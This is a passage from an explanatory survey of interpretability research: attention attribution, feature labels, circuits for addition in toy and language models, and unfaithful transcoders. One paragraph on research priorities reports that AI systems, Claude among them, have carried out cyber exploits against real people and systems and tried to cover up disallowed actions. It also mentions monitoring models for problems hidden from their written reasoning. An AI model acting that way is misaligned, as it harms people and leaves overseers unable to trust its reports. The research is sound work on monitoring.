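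Suppose the query contains a "multiple-choice answer needed" feature with strength 2, and the token "1945" has a "correct answer" feature with strength 3. If the weight for this pair is 0.5, it adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score of "1945". If the two wrong years score 0, the head gives "1945" an attention weight of 0.91. If one of the wrong years also scored 3, that attention weight would fall to 0.49, although the score of "1945" and the explanation for that score would be unchanged. A full explanation of the attention weight therefore also has to cover why the other tokens scored low, and Kamath and colleagues still look for such effects by hand.

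They also need to know which heads carry each edge. Between two features several layers apart, the number of possible routes explodes. With ten heads per layer and five layers, a signal can skip attention or pass through one head at each layer, which gives $11^5 = 161{,}051$ routes even if we ignore the token positions. Kamath and colleagues place an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention block. A head $h$ then contributes

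$$z_s\, z_t\,\big(d_t^\top O_h V_h\, d_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the head's fixed map from what it reads to what it writes, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight. The cost is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so the problem that transcoders solved comes back for that part of the graph.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the "1945" option. Reducing these features on that option and adding them to option A or C changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because errors obscured the inputs from the question.

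The method also turned up a mechanism Haiku uses to answer "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they clash. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23 was correct.

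Other researchers have used the same property of attention scores to study open models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies small subspaces of the queries and keys in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that carry interpretable features, such as a word's semantic category, and calculates how much each contributes to a score.

### Telling similar features apart by their connections

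A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes, but these can be misleading about what the feature does. When Claude has to name the colour of grass, two middle-layer features that both seem to be about green are active on the same token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

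The researchers suspected that later features would explain the difference. Virtual weights along the residual stream are the same for every prompt, so in principle they show what a feature affects in general. In practice, millions of features share the stream, and many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues had found two ways to reduce this interference. One is to look only at features active on a narrow task, such as adding two-digit numbers. The other is to weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

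$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight along the residual stream. The fraction is the source feature's average strength, weighted by the target's strength on each token. If this average is 3 and $V_{st}$ is 0.5, TWERA is 1.5. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is 0, even if $V_{st}$ is 4. TWERA therefore misses the effect of a source that always silences its target.

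Under this ranking, the two green features had very different connections. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and when they inhibited the second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

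To see whether this works more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group to identify that one, using different information about them. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5.

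| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| Texts, promoted tokens and downstream connections | 0.355 |

With the texts alone, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the score from 0.457 to 0.355, but that is about what we would get by moving the right feature up one place in three of ten groups of four. The researchers present the result as preliminary, and with only ten groups it could easily change. It is still a reason to check a feature's connections before trusting its label.

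### How the developers now see the method

These graphs take a lot of work to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs have taught the company a great deal, but that their outputs are complex and need interpretation. Partly for this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed their autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

Some researchers also question whether a trained substitute is needed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large models are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, rather than what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about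 1% of the cases they sampled. If this holds widely, it strengthens the case for circuits made of neurons, like those of Arora and colleagues.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the main aim of Anthropic's team used to be a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, by breaking the model into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring its activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning. Such monitoring is more urgent for newer models, which can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey also sees a growing need to find the causes of misbehaviour, because Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people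 and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

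## Addition as a worked case of features combining

Researchers have applied many of these methods to addition. The correct answer is easy to check, and a model can't find it by summing each number's separate effect on the logits. For example, knowing that $a$ ends in 6 doesn't make any last digit of $a+b$ more likely until we also know $b$. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how networks add, some for different networks and some for the same ones.

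### Adding angles

The simplest networks to study are small transformers trained on addition modulo $p$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, as a clock does with 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $p = 113$. They found that it places the numbers around several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the embedding contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. They proposed that the network then does the following:

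1. Combine the two numbers to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

2. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

3. Add up the scores from all frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

Only step 1 multiplies features of $a$ by features of $b$. Step 2 is linear, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed weights for each answer.

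For $11 + 3$ modulo 12 with $k = 1$, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 11 is at 330 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The cosine of the sum of these angles is $0.87 \times 0 - (-0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$, and the sine is $-0.5 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 1 = 0.87$. That is the position of 2, the right answer. Its score is 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, a gap of only 0.13. Adding a circle with $k = 5$ lowers the total for 1 and 3 to 0. The closest rivals are then 0 and 4, each with a total of 1, compared with 2 for the right answer. With $p = 113$, a single circle would give a gap of only 0.0015.

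The network used five frequencies, so if the account is right, ten directions in the MLP activations (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) should be enough to produce the answer. Nanda and colleagues tested this by ablation. The loss is the average of $-\log p(\text{correct answer})$, and random guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| What they kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.00000024 |
| Only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
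| Only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Everything in the MLP activations except the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. This is strong evidence that the output depends on $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, but weaker evidence about how the network computes them. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas containing products of sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3%. Those formulas describe the neurons' activations, but a network can produce such products in more than one way.

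The account also helped explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. Accuracy on new problems jumped after around 10,000 passes through the training data. The loss computed from the five frequencies alone had started to fall well before that, so the mechanism had been forming gradually.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so it could only add the two embeddings before its MLP block. The researchers concluded that the first network uses the procedure above, which they call the clock, and that the second uses a different one, which they call the pizza.

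The pizza starts from the average of the two points on the circle:

$$(x, y) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For all pairs with the same sum modulo $p$, this average lies on one line through the centre. The network needs to work out which line it is, regardless of the side of the centre the point is on. Zhong and colleagues give a simple version that does this with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLUs:

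$$\alpha = |x| - |y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2}$$

Because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, these are roughly $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, both multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. The score of $c$ is then $\alpha\cos(wc) + \beta\sin(wc)$. The trained network used a more complicated version of the same idea.

For $11 + 3$ modulo 12, the average is $(0.43, 0.25)$, which gives $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.35$. Their angle is about 63 degrees, and the closest number is 2, at 60 degrees. The answer is right, but its score depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are:

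| Problem | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their average is the centre, and every candidate gets a score of 0. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Circles with different frequencies have different nearly opposite pairs, so using several circles helps. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in the pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%.

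Both complete networks answer every problem correctly, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by how much the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. They divided the logit's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs. A ratio of 0 would mean that the difference alone determines the logit. The ratio was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the other.

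They also compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two gradients are equal. If it multiplies them, the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa, so the two gradients usually differ. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the other network.

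These tests cover only networks that arrange numbers in circles. About a third of the one-layer transformers in the study and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones did so. The others also learned the task, some with embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve.

### Are there really two mechanisms?

Later work suggests that the clock and the pizza have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at the input to each first-layer MLP neuron before its ReLU. In both kinds of transformer, this input is close to

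$$\cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2)$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are constants for each neuron. This is a sum of one term for $a$ and one for $b$, with no product.

They argue that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact form, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 4, must be 11. A prime modulus can't be split into factors like this. Instead, each active neuron narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on one circle, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further.

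This takes few frequencies. According to their formula, for a modulus of $p = 113$, four random frequencies are enough to give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least a tenth of its own value. For a modulus of 10,000, eight are enough.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then reanalysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and analysed each group's inputs together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the pizza's filled disc instead of the clock's circle. In both, neurons were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in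 practice.

This is good evidence that the two networks begin the computation in the same way, but their logits and gradients still differ. If both start from a disc, something later in the ordinary-attention network must remove most of the dependence on $a-b$.

A network can also approximately multiply two features, $a$ and $b$, even when every neuron only adds or subtracts them and applies a ReLU. As in the earlier bilinear example, the product $ab$ can be built from the squares of $a+b$ and $a-b$, and ReLUs can approximate those squares.

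### Helices in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, where numbers are in base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation for a number $a$ using nine quantities: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

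Adding angles on each circle gives the following for $36 + 59$:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

The straight line separates 95 from 195. The shorter periods help because neighbouring numbers on the period-100 circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could change the answer.

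To test the helix in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and patched its activation with the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for patching the whole original activation. The increase was 6.13 with the activations' nine main directions of variation and 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix. The helix carries most of the information about the first number that GPT-J uses in addition. However, the helix did worse than the nine main directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

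"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm. In this account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLP blocks in layers 14–18 then build the helix for $a+b$, and later MLP blocks convert that helix into logits. The paper modelled the inputs to about 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, using linear and periodic terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With all other neurons set to their averages, the modelled inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

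The evidence is weak for the middle step, in which the model combines the helices for $a$ and $b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that computation. The helix for $a+b$ on the last token doesn't establish that the model added by rotation, because another method could produce the answer in the same format. In Llama 3.1-8B, that helix also had less influence on the output than in the other two models.

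*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides further evidence that language models use these periodic features. It trained probes in Llama on addition problems, then used them to steer the model on tasks about concepts that repeat in a cycle, as the days of the week do. The interventions changed the answers as intended, though the probes had not been trained on those tasks.

But addition doesn't always produce circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that whether circles appear depends on how numbers are split into tokens. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights in training.

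### A collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

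A few such rules can be enough to pick out one number. Suppose three neurons are active on $36 + 59$. One adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 90 to 99, another to the logits of all odd numbers, and the third to the logits of all multiples of 5. Then 95 gets 3, and every other number gets at most 2. The neurons' contributions to the logits add up, but each neuron has already combined information from both 36 and 59.

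Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounts for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations, measured by the correct answer's logit. In its middle and late MLP blocks, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness. They then compared each important neuron's activity with a list of possible rules, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

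The researchers tested these labels by removing all neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. Selecting which neurons to remove for each problem lowered accuracy further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, which is hard to explain if the labels are arbitrary.

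They also checked why Llama3-8B sometimes gets problems wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but together those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. Predicting the output therefore requires knowing how strong each active rule is, as well as which rules are active.

### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graph that Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues made for $36 + 59$ in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main paths. One path works out the last digit. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates "the sum ends in 5". The other path estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to "the sum is near 92". Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95.

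The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such intermediate features. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives a sum $g(a) + h(b)$. Suppose it is active, meaning its input is above zero, for both $1+4$ and $2+3$. Then

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] > 0$$

Swapping the second numbers leaves the total unchanged:

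$$[g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 0$$

At least one of these brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for $1+3$ or $2+4$. Computing a feature that is active for exactly the pairs that add up to 5 therefore takes more than one step.

The researchers tested the two paths by setting features to the negative of their normal strengths. When they did this to the "ends in 6" features, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. This fits a model that still estimates the size correctly but adds 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same explanation, Haiku should have answered 92 when they suppressed "ends in 9", because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. The experiments are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule about what happens when one is damaged.

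The lookup feature is also active outside written sums, such as on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is evidence that Haiku reuses the step, though the researchers present a few examples and don't measure how much of Haiku's accuracy the paths explain across many problems.

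Haiku's explanation of its method differs from this computation. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for the answer 95 had the same features as before, with a rough estimate of the total instead of the carry used in the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

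### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from describing them at different levels. If a neuron is active whenever the sum ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the same neuron as a wave with period 10. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they may often be describing the same neurons. Haiku's last-digit path also resembles the circle with period 10, and its size path resembles the line and the circle with period 100.

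The descriptions don't match completely. Some of Haiku's features respond to numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few waves can't describe these features well. Nikankin and colleagues also regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models follow one general procedure. An exact rotation would work equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can miss some pairs. Errors don't settle the question, because a noisy rotation would make them too. Ameisen and colleagues' argument about sums and thresholds makes a compromise plausible, in which the model as a whole rotates a helix but does so with many neurons that each handle only some of the pairs. To find out, researchers would have to isolate the step that combines the two numbers and test whether it works the same way across all pairs.

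## Replacement models that match the output by a different mechanism

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 comes from an attribution graph, which traces connections in a transcoder, not in Haiku itself. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP blocks with few active features, but it doesn't have to take the same steps. A transcoder that takes different steps may fit the training data but fail on other inputs.

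Olah thinks researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders. An SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed. Its features may divide the vector awkwardly, but they still add up to it, apart from the error. A transcoder describes how one vector leads to another, so it can be wrong about the cause even if all its features have clear meanings and its error is small. Each transcoder has to match the real output of its block after a single nonlinearity, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's, but Olah built a small example showing that the two can still differ.

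### A feature that memorises one data point

The network in Olah's example turns each input number into its absolute value, which takes two ReLUs per number:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data learned almost exactly these ReLUs.

Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

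$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognises $p$ and writes $p$. It would be correct if the network had memorised $p$, but the network treats $p$ like any other input. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they were no longer active at $p$.

A simplified version, in which no input number is negative, shows what goes wrong. Let the memorising feature be $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and replace $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. For the first three numbers, this gives:

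| Input | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it needs one active feature at $p$ instead of three. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, this reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1. In the simplified version, errors occur only when at least two of the first three numbers are nonzero. If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, this happens on fewer than 1% of the other inputs, so the errors add little to the training loss. Olah found that features that memorise need both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two determines whether they form.

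### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The network and the transcoder give the same output at $p$, but they respond differently to small changes in the input. The Jacobian records these responses. It is a table of derivatives whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three numbers at $p$, the simplified example has

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

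Raising $x_2$ slightly raises only $y_2$ in the network, but it raises all three outputs in the transcoder. Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2$$

The sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians' entries is 6 in the example. Computing a full Jacobian for every training input would take an enormous amount of computation in a real model, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$, which takes little computation with backpropagation, and compares the results. If the entries of $v$ are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference between the products is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

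With the Jacobian term in the loss, the transcoder no longer learned the memorising feature, although its features for the first three numbers were still slightly wrong. But a transcoder can lower the Jacobian term without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to a penalty on the sum of activation strengths, but its large derivative can still help lower the Jacobian term. The tanh penalty comes closer to counting active features, which makes such features a less effective way to lower the loss.

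Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. Suppose a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should contain one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would reproduce the interference that researchers want it to remove. Olah therefore recommends a better match but not a perfect one, and presents the note as preliminary.

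Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLPs they replace. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that copy a single MLP neuron, meaning that their encoder and decoder vectors closely match that neuron's weights. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons.

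Superposition could explain some of the mismatch, so 0.3 doesn't mean 70% of the transcoder is wrong. The 0.05 is more worrying, because transcoders are supposed to find features that single neurons don't show. These features do detect real things in the text. For example, transcoder features picked to detect particular two-word phrases were usually most active on those phrases, while neurons picked in the same way almost never were. It is less clear that the MLP block uses such features to compute its output.

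### Cross-layer features that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested what happens when the original network needs two steps. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

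$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 only when both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features at all. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and output both the intermediate values and the final answer. Its circuit therefore runs straight from the inputs to $i$, but in the real network $i$ depends on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and cutting that connection destroys the answer. Separate transcoders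 for each layer recovered the two steps.

We can write the shortcut for the final answer by hand as

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$
$$+\ \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3)$$

For a true input, exactly one of the four terms is 1. For every other input, all four are 0.

Approximating a deep computation in one step usually takes more features, which should discourage shortcuts. But the penalty rises less when an already active feature writes to more layers than when new features activate, because the penalty depends on the length of all a feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Four decoder vectors of length 1 in one feature have a joint length of 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. The tanh makes the increase from extra vectors even smaller. If a feature with one decoder vector already has a penalty of 0.995,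 giving it three more of equal length adds only about 0.005, while activating another feature like it adds 0.995.

Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length of each layer's decoder vector separately and adding the lengths, or letting features write only to the next few layers. They hadn't tested either change. Someone who had tried the first on Qwen 3 reported that it made little difference to the distribution of active features across layers.

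### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the correct circuits in a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers in all layers. They trained the per-layer transcoders jointly and kept the other conditions matched, so the difference probably comes from the cross-layer decoders.

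A comparison in Gemma-2-2B added up the positive connections in attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution to the top answer grew steadily with depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker because different groups trained the two transcoders. Some concentration in early layers is also expected, since cross-layer transcoders are meant to represent a feature once when a model repeats it in layer after layer.

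The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same prediction. For example, the MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another responds to lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that Gemma combines general grammar with some memorised text. In the cross-layer graph, the important features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

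Lange and colleagues checked whether the verb-list features are specific to the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder.

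This shows that the per-layer features track something general and can control the verb's form. It doesn't prove that Gemma normally uses them to predict "sell", because steering can work through a route the model doesn't use. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be the right one here. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some evidence against cross-layer features. In two open cross-layer transcoders, they found that features that relied more on writing to other layers resembled the nearest neuron less (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93). But a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would also match any single neuron poorly.

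### Does a different mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

One reader of Lange and colleagues' work objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The handwritten shortcut shows that the result depends on which numbers we pick:

| $(a, b, c, d)$ | Network | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
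| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, −1, 1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The researchers welcomed the test but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

The reader's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. But as with the two sorting algorithms, changing an intermediate step can reveal a difference that doesn't show in the outputs. If we force $e$ to 0 on the first input in the table, the network's output drops from 1 to 0, but the shortcut's stays at 1 because the shortcut never uses $e$.

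Transcoders can also fail on familiar text when the conditions inside the model change. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained per-layer transcoders for a four-layer language model to match the model's final output instead of each block's output. In one setup, every transcoder received the original model's residual stream. In the other, it received the stream as altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. If each transcoder had learned what its MLP block does, the choice of setup should matter little. The table gives the increase in the model's prediction loss, which was 2.71 before any replacement:

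| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the altered stream |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the altered stream | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained on the altered stream had partly learned to correct one another's errors, which produces a good final output without accurately describing any one block.

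Parameter decomposition, the method in the last row, splits the model's own weight matrices into sums of simple parts. For each token, it marks a few parts as needed. Training then removes combinations of the other parts, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the output. Some combinations are chosen at random, and others by searching for those whose removal changes the output most.

This discourages narrow parts like those Olah's transcoder learned. Suppose the method split one real mechanism into 100 pieces, each suited to a different input, and marked only one as needed for each input. Removing the other 99 would leave the right output, but leaving a random half of them in place would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders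 used nearly all their extra features.

The best transcoders outperform the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for. The decomposition held up when a search for damaging combinations ran for about 20 steps, but not when the search ran for 160.

### Training a model with few connections

Another way to avoid an unfaithful substitute is to train the model itself to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

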